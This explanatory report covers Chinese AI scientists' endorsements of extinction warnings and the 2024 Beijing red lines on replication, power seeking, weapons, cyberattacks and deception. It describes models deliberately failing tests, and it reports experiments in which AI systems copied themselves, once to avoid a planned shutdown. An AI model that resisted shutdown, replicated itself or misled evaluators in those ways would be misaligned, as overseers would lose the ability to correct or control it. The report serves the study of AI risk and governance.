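# Chinese scientists' endorsements of AI extinction warnings and red lines, and whether they reach policymakers

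## Who are the Chinese scientists warning about AI, and what are they warning of?

Since 2023, some of China's best-known AI scientists and policy scholars have joined Western colleagues in signing public statements about the dangers of advanced AI, including human extinction. The statements bind no government, but the Chinese signatories include heads of institutes at leading state universities, and some of them advise ministries. These roles raise the question of whether the warnings have reached China's leaders and changed the country's policy or conduct.

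Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is among the most outspoken of the group. He is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. On 4 July 2024, at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he said that people had suddenly found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves. "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he added. The quotation comes from *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. His warning was conditional, because he was arguing for work on safety. He said the destruction could come from the nature of the machines or from the malice of people using them.

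*让人工智能既“聪明”又可信* (Gao, Ye and colleagues, 2024), a local newspaper report from the same opening day, gave a calmer account. In it, Yao described three kinds of risk: larger versions of familiar internet dangers, social upheaval from unemployment, and a threat to survival from a force too disruptive to handle. He said scientists care more about the first and the third. Raj Reddy, another Turing laureate on the panel, thought it better to study productivity. Yao also lectured at a side forum that day. The organisers' summary, *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2024 • Forum on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Tsinghua University's I-AIIG, 2024), reports that he discussed problems ranging from existential threats to ordinary ones, such as models that memorise private data. He wanted basic research on how to build safe systems and a governance framework suited to China's conditions.

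### The computer scientists

Yao was born in China, spent thirty years at American universities, and returned in 2004 to join Tsinghua, where he created the Yao Class, a very selective programme whose graduates have founded leading AI start-ups. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, calls him perhaps the most respected computer scientist in the country, and President Xi Jinping has sent him a public letter of praise. As of June 2026, he was dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and its College of AI (Tsinghua University, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026).

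In a July 2025 interview for Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual work, was arriving faster than anticipated. He also worries as a theorist, pointing out that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design.

Zhang Ya-Qin was president of the search company Baidu before he moved to Tsinghua, where he is Chair Professor and founding dean of the Institute for AI Industry Research. With Yao and two Western scientists he started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), the meetings that produced several of the joint statements. On 5 July 2024 he spoke at a Shanghai forum hosted by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that convenes AI safety discussions. His concerns included loss of control, misuse, robots and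 the existential risks of AGI. His proposed remedies included clear red lines and a rule of thumb that 10% of AI research and development should go to safety or security.

Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, works on brain-inspired AI and AI ethics. He directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. In July 2023, he told the UN Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. He saw a long-term risk from superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all mental work, because "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and he thought finding such reasons might take decades. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* quotes the remark. It is a memo by the Machine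 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that favours an international halt to building superintelligence.

Two more computer scientists come from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research laboratory founded in 2018. Huang Tiejun, its chairman and a professor at Peking University, wrote as early as 2015 about machines that might surpass the human brain, according to the essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* Zhang HongJiang was the academy's founding chairman.

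### A policy scholar and a former diplomat

Xue Lan studies technology policy. He heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) and is dean of the university's Schwarzman Scholars master's programme. He is also an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI. In 2021 that committee issued ethical norms with a clause on keeping AI under human control.

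In a speech in Shanghai on 4 July 2024, Xue listed loss of control among the technical challenges of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Quoting only that remark would misrepresent his position. According to Shi (2024), in the Shanghai newspaper report *双轮并行，“发展治理”成核心共识*, Xue also asked for patience with new applications, wanted market forces to play a larger role, and cautioned against regulation so far ahead of the technology that it would depress the industry's expectations.

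Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which has held long-running talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. In February 2025 she introduced the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in a *South China Morning Post* article, describing the new network as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. She raised possible risks from both present and future systems. She also disagreed with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian Turing laureate who has warned against releasing powerful models openly. Fu conceded that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency helps people find faults. As Singer and colleagues point out, many of the world's leading developers of open models are Chinese, so she was also defending the way Chinese companies work.

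English-language accounts often call all these people scientists, though their expertise differs. MIRI lists Xue with Yao and Zeng as "prominent scientists". In *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*, US senator Bernie Sanders's office said his April 2026 panel, which included Xue and Zeng, would feature leading AI scientists from both countries. Yao is speaking within his field when he says that nobody can yet guarantee how an AI system will behave. Xue has no special authority on that point, but he knows how Chinese ministries make rules, and Fu knows what a Chinese diplomat can say abroad. Yao and Zeng are therefore better sources on how dangerous AI is, while Xue and Fu are probably better sources on whether anyone in government is listening.

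The same scientist can appear under different names. Chinese usage puts the surname first, but English lists often reverse the order, so Zeng Yi and Yi Zeng are the same man, as are Xue Lan and Lan Xue. Yao Qizhi goes by Andrew Yao abroad. Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhang HongJiang are different people who share a surname.

### Extinction, loss of control, misuse and red lines

Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans, by whatever means.

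One route is loss of control, meaning any situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Zeng and Yao worry that developers could build a system that is more capable than they are and has different aims, and that it would keep them from interfering. Deception would make this much harder to prevent, because developers judge a model largely by how it behaves in tests. In June 2025 Yao warned that large models would deceive people once they became intelligent enough. Tsinghua University's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章* (2024) reported that Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue joined other experts in writing an article on extreme AI risks in the journal *Science*. The article raised the prospect of an "irreversible" loss of human control over autonomous systems.

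Some Chinese experts use "loss of control" more loosely, to describe problems other than runaway superintelligence. Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research at Tsinghua, told an audience in 2022 that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was talking about neural networks that engineers cannot reliably steer, and the dangers he stressed at the time were deepfakes and biased algorithms.

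Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with AI, such as launching a cyberattack or designing a pathogen. It doesn't require the AI to disobey, and a system that follows every instruction may be more useful to a terrorist. Misuse could kill a great many people without threatening the species, and loss of control could in principle leave humans alive but no longer in charge. Neither term means the same thing as extinction risk, though all three appear in the same statements.

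A red line is a behaviour or capability that AI systems should never be allowed to have, whatever the benefit. Most safety rules, by contrast, let a developer weigh a hazard against the product's benefits. Signatories of a 2024 statement in Beijing listed specific red lines.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

Chinese uses a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". For years senior Communist Party leaders have called for AI that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable. Translating *anquan* as "safe" makes this sound like a call for systems that do not malfunction or escape their operators' control. If it is translated as "secure", the slogan sounds more like a demand for technology that foreign powers can neither penetrate nor cut off. Sheehan judges that the context of the slogan pointed to national security and sovereign control. The word "controllable" does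 not resolve the ambiguity. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* in July 2026 that control in Chinese AI policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

Even people who care about AI catastrophe do not consistently distinguish "safety" from "security" in English. CnAISDA introduced itself in Paris in 2025 with a document in Chinese and English, which Singer and colleagues reprint. The Chinese phrase 人工智能安全技术 appears in it three times. It is translated as "AI safety technologies" in one place and as "AI security" research in another.

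In a third sense, which has been the main one for the internet regulator, AI safety means keeping politically unwelcome content out of what AI systems produce. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes national standards, in force from November 2025, that list 31 safety and security risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Developers must test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions and update it every month. One of the bodies behind the standards helped write a set of sample questions that treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. The article's author, Alex Colville, concludes that Western observers who think China is converging on their idea of AI safety are partly misreading a censorship programme.

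That is a good reason to distrust the word alone in an official document, but a much weaker reason to doubt the scientists, because Yao's talk of elimination and Zeng's of extinction are clear in translation. Sheehan thinks the two sides used the same word for fundamentally different things for a time, but he told China Media Project in an interview that their scientific communities might now be talking about the same thing. With government texts, it is safer to look past the word to the hazard described, whether that is a banned opinion, a hacked server, or a machine that nobody can switch off.

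### Who would have to listen, and why it matters abroad

The Politburo, about two dozen senior Communist Party leaders under Xi, sets the direction of the whole system. The State Council, under Premier Li Qiang, runs the government. Below it, the Ministry of Science and Technology handles research policy and has issued ethical norms for AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the companies and has its own research institutes, some of which belong to CnAISDA. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, wrote the country's first binding rules on algorithms and deepfakes. These bodies compete to lead on AI, so scientists who persuade one of them may not persuade the others.

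Whether Chinese scientists' warnings reach policymakers matters abroad because it affects what other governments should do. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US vice president JD Vance said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Someone who wants the United States to race can accept that Yao is sincere and still argue that Chinese leaders will press ahead whatever their professors sign. On this view, American restraint would give China the lead without removing the danger. Part of the case comes from China Media Project, which argues that the Party's plans for AI as a source of national strength seriously constrain individual scientists and companies.

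Advocates of coordination need the opposite to be true, at least partly. A commentary from CISS, Fu's centre at Tsinghua University, objects to the American language of "winning the AI race", arguing that no country can manage the gravest risks alone. Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, makes a similar case from Hong Kong and proposes joint risk assessment. MIRI lists remarks by Zeng, Yao and Xue alongside speeches by Xi and his diplomats as signs that China is willing to make a deal. But Zeng's remarks are evidence about the Chinese state only if he has a working connection to it. Even then, agreement might not follow. Sheehan thinks even narrow technical cooperation requires both sides to recognise a common threat, and he still expects competition to make any binding agreement unlikely.

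## What did Chinese scientists sign in 2023?

Between March and October 2023, scientists at mainland Chinese institutions put their names to four international texts about the dangers of AI. The first was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), in March. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about extinction, followed in May. In October, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) made a longer argument with policy demands. The first IDAIS meeting, held near Oxford the same month, ended with a joint statement.

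| Text | Date in 2023 | Names from mainland China |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | 22 March | Zeng Yi, Huang Tiejun |
| Statement on AI Risk | 30 May | At launch: Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhan Xianyuan |
| *Managing AI Risks* | October | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Gao Qiqi |
| IDAIS Oxford statement | 31 October | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhang HongJiang |

### A six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, called on all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols that made systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also asked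 for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

The letter's argument was that labs were racing to build systems that even their makers could not understand or reliably control. One of its questions was whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". The word "extinction" does not appear in the body of the letter.

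By 5 May, 27,565 people had signed the letter. Zeng Yi is the only person from a mainland Chinese institution on the Future of Life Institute's list of more than a hundred prominent signatories. The evidence that Huang Tiejun signed is less direct. He is not on that list, but *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* names him as a signatory. His signature could be fake, because pranksters added false names to the letter before its release, but his later remarks are consistent with his having signed. In mid-2025 he claimed, implausibly, that the letter was the reason OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.

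In the same 2025 interview, Huang said the right response to AI risk was to speed up defences without limiting capabilities. He argued that people should build a stronger shield rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp. This position is hard to reconcile with even a short pause.

Neither man helped write the letter. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff drafted the text after consulting Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. Everyone else learned of it when the institute asked them to sign. The institute acknowledged that not every signatory agreed with everything in it.

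Zeng gave his own reasons in an interview with the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao*, titled *对话曾毅* ("A conversation with Zeng Yi") (Shen, 2023). He said that large generative models could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks, and that companies were rushing to build them while few people discussed prevention. He thought a six-month pause would be much better than no preparation, but too short to think the risks through and guard against them.

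He warned of false information, the loss of trust between people, and the habit of handing decisions to tools that cannot bear responsibility for them. He called the models of the time information processing that merely looks intelligent. He thought AI might be a more urgent challenge than climate change, but he did not mention extinction, which he raised at the UN Security Council two months later.

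Other Chinese experts were divided over the letter. The South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* found supporters in mainland China and Hong Kong, as well as practitioners who accused the organisers of spreading fear. Two research centres run by Zeng tried to measure opinion with an anonymous online questionnaire, which 566 people across China had answered by 4 April. CLAI and CAIEG's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) reported that about 27% of respondents backed the letter's proposed pause, and almost 6% wanted a pause on all research into large models. Another 31% opposed a pause, and 30% thought it would have no effect. Opposition was 46% among respondents who worked on large models.

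The same respondents were much more willing to accept rules. About 91% wanted a compulsory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in services to society, and 81% of those who worked on large models agreed. Someone who had signed the letter ran the poll online, so the exact percentages are only a rough guide to Chinese opinion. But the gap between a third and nine-tenths is large, and the two texts that senior Chinese scientists put their names to in October also strongly favoured rules.

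### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. Its signatories hold that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other society-wide dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it, as did his fellow Turing laureate Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) explains that staff confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, so the list is more dependable than the pause letter's early lists.

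TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, counted three Chinese experts among the more than 370 signatories at launch: Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhan Xianyuan, an assistant professor at Tsinghua. Neither Andrew Yao nor Xue Lan was among the three or among the many hundreds of names that the Center for AI Safety displayed in October 2024, though people often add them to this group. Their absence does not mean they disagreed, since the centre may never have asked them.

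Later Chinese additions to that longer list include Zhang Jianyi, a professor at the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute; Cai Hengjin, a computer science professor at Wuhan University; and Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI. Two company researchers, Qin Hongwei of SenseTime and Zhang Hongyi of ByteDance, also signed, though the list does not give the country where either works. Apart from Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng, none of these people has anything like Yao's standing in China. The mistake about Yao matters because, without him, the statement is weaker evidence that China's top computer scientists had endorsed an extinction warning by May 2023.

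### What a signature on the sentence means

Anyone who signs in good faith accepts that AI could cause human extinction, that people can reduce this risk, and that doing so should be a global priority. They may think extinction is unlikely or almost certain. Even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, which could be reason enough for a signatory to rank the risk alongside pandemics.

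The sentence also includes no date, cause or policy, so it could be signed both by someone who fears a superintelligence escaping control in ten years and by someone who fears a terrorist with an engineered virus in fifty. Its ranking of the risk is loose too. The centre used the stronger phrase "on Scale with Nuclear War" in its press release headline, but the signatories agreed only to the sentence, which says "alongside".

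People can sign such a short text while meaning quite different things. Sam Altman signed as head of OpenAI, which was building some of the most powerful AI systems in the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky signed as a co-founder of MIRI, which wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Beyond the statement itself, the two men agree on very little about what should happen next. So nobody can tell from Zhang Ya-Qin's signature whether he wants Chinese labs to slow down.

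The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept the statement short. It said that experts can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might make this easier and open up discussion. It also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. Common knowledge is something everyone knows and knows that the others know. A professor who worries about extinction but expects colleagues to laugh will keep quiet. If the colleagues have the same worry and the same fear, each will mistake the others' silence for disagreement.

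A public list of names can break that silence, and it works better with more names on it. Every extra clause in the statement would have put off some signatories. A demand for licences, for instance, would have lost people who share the worry but dislike licensing. The statement's brevity may have helped particularly in China, because a professor at a state university could sign without taking a position on any government's policy, including Beijing's.

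This is a good defence of the sentence, given its organisers' purpose. The signatures are strong evidence that some serious scientists in China think AI could cause human extinction, but almost no evidence of what those scientists would ask a government to do.

### Yao and Xue join in October

The October paper is much more useful for that. It has 24 authors, with Yao third after Bengio and Hinton. The others include Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Gao Qiqi, who is at the East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai.

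Bengio and colleagues see no fundamental reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. They write that companies are racing to build general systems that match or exceed people at most mental work, and are also working on systems that plan and act on their own. They argue that nobody knows how to make such a system follow complex human values reliably, so it might pursue harmful goals because a malicious person chose them or because a well-meaning developer made a mistake. A capable enough system could then win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself across servers worldwide, and exploit flaws in the software that banks, armies and governments depend on.

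People could also lose control without the system plotting against them. Companies and armed forces that fear falling behind might hand it more and more decisions, and cut back on human checks because they are slow and expensive. In either case, the loss of control could be permanent. The paper says this could end in a large-scale loss of life and "the marginalization or even extinction of humanity". It gives no probability, but says people should take seriously the possibility that general AI will outperform humans in many critical fields "within this decade or the next".

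Their demands are specific:

- Large technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.
- Regulators should require developers to register models and report incidents. They should also protect whistleblowers, monitor the use of supercomputers, and test advanced systems for dangerous capabilities before release.
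- Developers should be legally liable for harms that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.
- Governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to pause it if worrying capabilities appear.
- Until such rules exist, companies should state in advance which safety measures they will take if they find particular red-line capabilities in their systems.

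The pause proposed here is conditional. Bengio and his co-authors wanted governments to have the power to stop development when those governments saw a reason to. In March, Bengio had also signed a Future of Life Institute letter that asked every lab to stop immediately, whatever its latest model could do.

Xue's support for these demands is in slight tension with his later warning about regulating too far ahead of the technology. The two positions are compatible, since the paper proposes sparing academic research and small, predictable models from heavy rules and concentrating on a few frontier systems. Still, someone who had read only the paper would think Xue was keener on regulation than he is.

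Co-authoring a paper is a stronger commitment than signing somebody else's letter, because academics answer for the claims in their papers. But 24 people cannot all have drafted a text this short, and an author who disliked one demand might have accepted it for the sake of the rest. The three Tsinghua professors and their co-authors published a revised version of this paper in *Science* in 2024, titled *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*.

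### The first IDAIS statement

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the last text of the year and, with Bengio and Russell, convened the meeting that produced it at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. FAR.AI, the AI safety nonprofit that organised the event, described its purpose in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) as building a shared understanding of the risks, informing talks between governments, and preparing for cooperation to prevent the worst outcomes, including human extinction. FAR.AI's partners were the Ditchley Foundation and Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Two of the four conveners worked at Tsinghua, which supports treating the statement as evidence of Chinese opinion, though a sceptic could object that all three organisations are Western.

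The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reproduces the statement in English and Chinese. It came out on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley Park summit, where China and other countries agreed a declaration on frontier AI (UK government, 2023). Nineteen people signed the statement, four of whom worked in mainland China: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhang HongJiang. Xue did not sign.

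In the English text, the signatories believe AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". Existential risk is slightly broader than extinction, because people often use the term to include a permanent collapse or loss of human power that leaves survivors. The Chinese text is stronger, with *jiang* (将), "will", where the English has "may". The Chinese does use *keneng* (可能), "may", a few lines earlier, in the statement that AI could soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction.

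There is a similar difference in what developers owe regulators. Under the English version, they should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction that a system will not cross certain red lines, while under the Chinese version they must prove this to obtain approval. These differences could be hasty translation errors, so they are weak evidence of intent. But a single list of signatories covers both versions, so the Chinese signatories did not soften the warning for readers at home.

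The May sentence specified no remedy, so someone could sign it and consistently oppose every measure in the Oxford statement. The Oxford signatories asked for registration of every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and models derived from them. They also wanted independent auditors to check the security and safety of frontier models, and governments to monitor large data centres and track accidents. Developers would have to give the authorities their risk assessments and predictions of how their systems would behave.

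The signatories' most drastic demand is that any AI system that crosses a red line be shut down immediately, along with all its copies, and that governments cooperate to keep the ability to do this. That would be very hard with an open model. Once thousands of people have downloaded it, no government knows where all the copies are, and registration helps only if the owners comply. The demand therefore greatly affects China's open-model developers.

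Like the paper, the statement calls on leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI research and development to safety. It also calls on government agencies to fund academic and nonprofit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. Zhang Ya-Qin endorsed that fraction twice in one month, but by July 2024 his own rule of thumb was 10%. He may have changed his mind or settled on a figure that companies might accept. Either way, signing a detailed text does not prove that a signatory would defend every number in it.

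The Oxford signatories also left important terms undefined. They gave no figure for the level of capability that should trigger registration, and they asked for "clear red lines" without specifying any. They took up that task at their next meeting, in Beijing in March 2024.

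## What red lines did the 2024 Beijing statement draw, and have AI systems crossed them?

In March 2024, scientists from China and the West agreed in Beijing on five red lines for AI. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval and help, seek undue power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers and regulators about any of these. AI systems have since copied themselves in laboratory tests, and they have probably crossed the line on cyberattacks too. The other red lines are harder to judge, mainly because the signatories set no thresholds.

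### The meeting and its signatories

The second IDAIS meeting took place on 10 and 11 March at the Aman Summer Palace, a Beijing hotel. According to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the Safe AI Forum, then a project of FAR.AI, hosted it in partnership with BAAI. Having a Chinese co-host this time makes the resulting statement harder to dismiss as a foreign text that Chinese scientists merely signed.

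Twenty-four people signed the statement. By IDAIS's list, 13 of them worked in mainland China, up from four at Oxford. Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhang HongJiang signed again. Joining them were Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Huang Tiejun, BAAI director Wang Zhongyuan, and Yang Yaodong, who runs a Peking University group working on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Huang's signature is a little surprising, because several of the red lines are capability limits of the kind he argued against a year later.

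The other four came from business. Zhang Peng was chief executive of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer of large models, and Li Hang was head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Tian Tian ran RealAI, and Edward Tian was an investor. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, pointed out that neither Zhang Peng nor Li had previously expressed major concern about frontier AI. It added that the statement has no binding requirements, so neither company had committed to any safety measure.

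On the second day the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and to chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. The organisers reported that officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", but they had an incentive to report a warm reception and didn't name the officials or their ministries. Two weeks later Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, said in a speech on AI governance that AI might threaten humanity's common interests, but AI Safety in China found no new official position in the speech.

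### What each line forbids

Each red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is only a sentence or two long, and small differences in wording change what counts as crossing it. No system should "be able to" copy itself, carry out a serious cyberattack or keep deceiving its regulators, so a system crosses these lines by having the ability, even if it never uses it. The line on power seeking bans only the act, so a system capable of seizing power complies as long as it doesn't seek it.

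A developer can test for an ability before release by asking the system to use it under controlled conditions. It is much harder to find out whether the system will use it unasked, a year later, on someone else's computer. But banning an ability also restricts useful skills, because an AI needs much the same skills to manage servers well as it would to copy itself onto one.

The replication line covers both exact copies and new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities", except those made with "explicit human approval and assistance". Read literally, the "and" means that an AI able to copy itself without help would cross the line even if its owner had approved the copying. The signatories presumably wanted systems to depend on people because a system that needs help to copy itself cannot escape human control. The statement does not define "improve", which could mean anything from rewriting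 its own instructions to training a successor.

Under the statement's red line on power, no AI system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". Almost any useful agent acquires something, such as a password, a budget or more computing time. The word "unduly" allows this, but the signatories gave no example of an undue increase and did not say who would decide. A trading program that makes its owner rich, for example, gains influence over a market, and nobody could tell from the text whether it has gained too much.

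Under the weapons line, no AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design weapons of mass destruction. The signatories did not specify a baseline for this increase. The same system might add a great deal to what a novice can find online but nothing to what a state weapons programme already knows. The line also mentions violations of the biological and chemical weapons conventions. Those treaties bind states, so the phrase makes most sense if the violator is a government helped by AI.

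The cyberattack line applies to systems able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". A theft in which a person directs the AI at every step does not cross this line, however large the loss, because the AI did not act autonomously. The signatories did not specify how large a loss must be to count as serious.

The deception line protects the testing of the other four. Under it, no system should be able to consistently make its designers or regulators misjudge how likely or able it is to cross the other lines. Suppose a model can tell that it is being tested and deliberately fails at hacking. Its developer would wrongly conclude that it is safe on cyberattacks and base later decisions on that mistake. If a system can do this reliably, good test results on the other four lines are worthless. The line covers only consistent deception of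 designers or regulators, so lying to ordinary users does not break it, and neither does a single lie that the developer catches. Crossing this line is hard to prove because a system that had fully crossed it would appear to have crossed none of the five.

### Does a laboratory that lets AI write its code break the replication line?

Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, with engineers directing and reviewing the work. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this overstates the gain in productivity. Axios covered the report in June in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

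The Claude model in use does not change as it writes, but it is helping to create a more capable successor, and the red line on self-improvement expressly covers new systems. Whether the line has been crossed therefore depends on whether humans approve and assist the work. Staff approve the changes, and they assist by choosing the goals, deciding which experiments are worth running and supplying the computers. On this reading, the laboratory has not crossed the line.

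Human approval is becoming less thorough, though. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they are merged. An engineer responsible for eight times as much code can hardly read all of it as closely as before. The signatories did not say whether a person has to understand a change to approve it.

The words "be able to" cause a bigger difficulty, because they ban an ability rather than a laboratory's conduct. If next year's model could design and train its successor alone, it would cross the line even if the laboratory kept every one of its current approval steps. Anthropic is therefore within the line only if Claude still needs people for that work. The company says it does, writing of full self-improvement, "We are not there yet."

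### How the signatories wanted to enforce the lines

The signatories asked governments to immediately start registering models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. As at Oxford, they gave no figures for these thresholds. Registration was meant to ensure that governments knew about the most advanced AI within their borders and had ways to stop dangerous models from spreading or running.

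Registration does not stop a government from tolerating dangerous models, so the signatories added a penalty. National regulators would adopt globally aligned requirements, an international audit would check each country's rules against them, and a country that failed would lose access to global markets. In principle, this gives governments a strong incentive to regulate their companies properly, but the United States and China would both have to let outsiders audit their regulation, and either might decide that its home market was big enough to ignore a failed audit. The signatories also wanted multilateral institutions with enforcement powers to keep the most dangerous technologies from spreading while sharing the benefits of AI broadly.

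Developers would have to "convincingly demonstrate" that a system will not cross a line, using rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. If regulators instead had to prove that a system was dangerous, developers could sell one that nobody understood.

The easiest way for a developer to meet this burden is to show that its system isn't capable enough to be dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, designed its replication tests to support such arguments. AISI says that a model that can't do all the component tasks of replication probably can't replicate, but that passing every test wouldn't prove it can. Once models start passing, developers need a different kind of argument. Mathematical proof would be best, but Yao himself complains that modern AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms.

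The signatories also repeated the Oxford demand that developers and government funders spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. But within weeks, Zhang HongJiang told a roundtable that at least 10 or 15% should go to safety and security because AI might lead to human extinction, AI Safety in China reported. For comparison, he said that makers of nuclear power equipment spend 95% of their research and development costs on safety. Zhang Ya-Qin was also proposing 10%, so the one-third figure looks more like an aspiration than something the Chinese signatories expected to get.

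The Beijing statement does not repeat the Oxford demand to shut down any system that crosses a red line, and it names no one to decide whether a system has crossed one. Nine months later, a group of Chinese researchers announced that two systems had crossed a red line.

### The Fudan experiments

The announcement came from Fudan University in Shanghai, where Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, tested systems built on two models that anyone can download. These were Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 72 billion. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.) In ten trials per system, the researchers told the system to replicate itself and then left it alone. They counted a trial as a success if a separate, working copy was running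 at the end. The Llama system succeeded in five trials and the Qwen system in nine, and neither ever refused the instruction.

With only ten trials, the Llama system's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters. This uncertainty hardly matters for a ban on an ability, since one genuine success shows that the system has that ability.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 32 systems, again with ten trials each. The copy now had to run in a separate computing environment. Eleven systems succeeded at least once, and the best two succeeded in seven of their ten trials. The smallest successful models had about 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. Systems with higher scores for general ability tended to replicate more often (correlation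 0.69). The researchers also gave a system an unrelated task during which it could discover that people meant to shut it down, and they reported cases in which it copied itself without being told to.

These findings contradicted those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested stronger models and reported minimal risk. Pan and colleagues argued that the companies had not drawn out enough of their models' abilities and had published too few details for anyone to repeat the tests. The tests also differed in what they measured, since the companies scored separate sub-tasks and the Fudan group required a finished copy.

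The Beijing line covers what a system is able to do, and a system that can copy itself on request has that ability whether or not anyone makes the request. This answers the objection that the systems in the Fudan test had approval because the researchers told them to replicate in the main experiments.

The objection about assistance is stronger, because the researchers gave each system somewhere to put its copy. A runaway system would have to find or pay for a computer, and models were much weaker at that. *RepliBench*, the AISI test suite, has 86 tasks that cover copying, obtaining resources and surviving for long periods. The five frontier models tested succeeded on many components but struggled to pass identity checks and keep copies running reliably. Its developers concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication.

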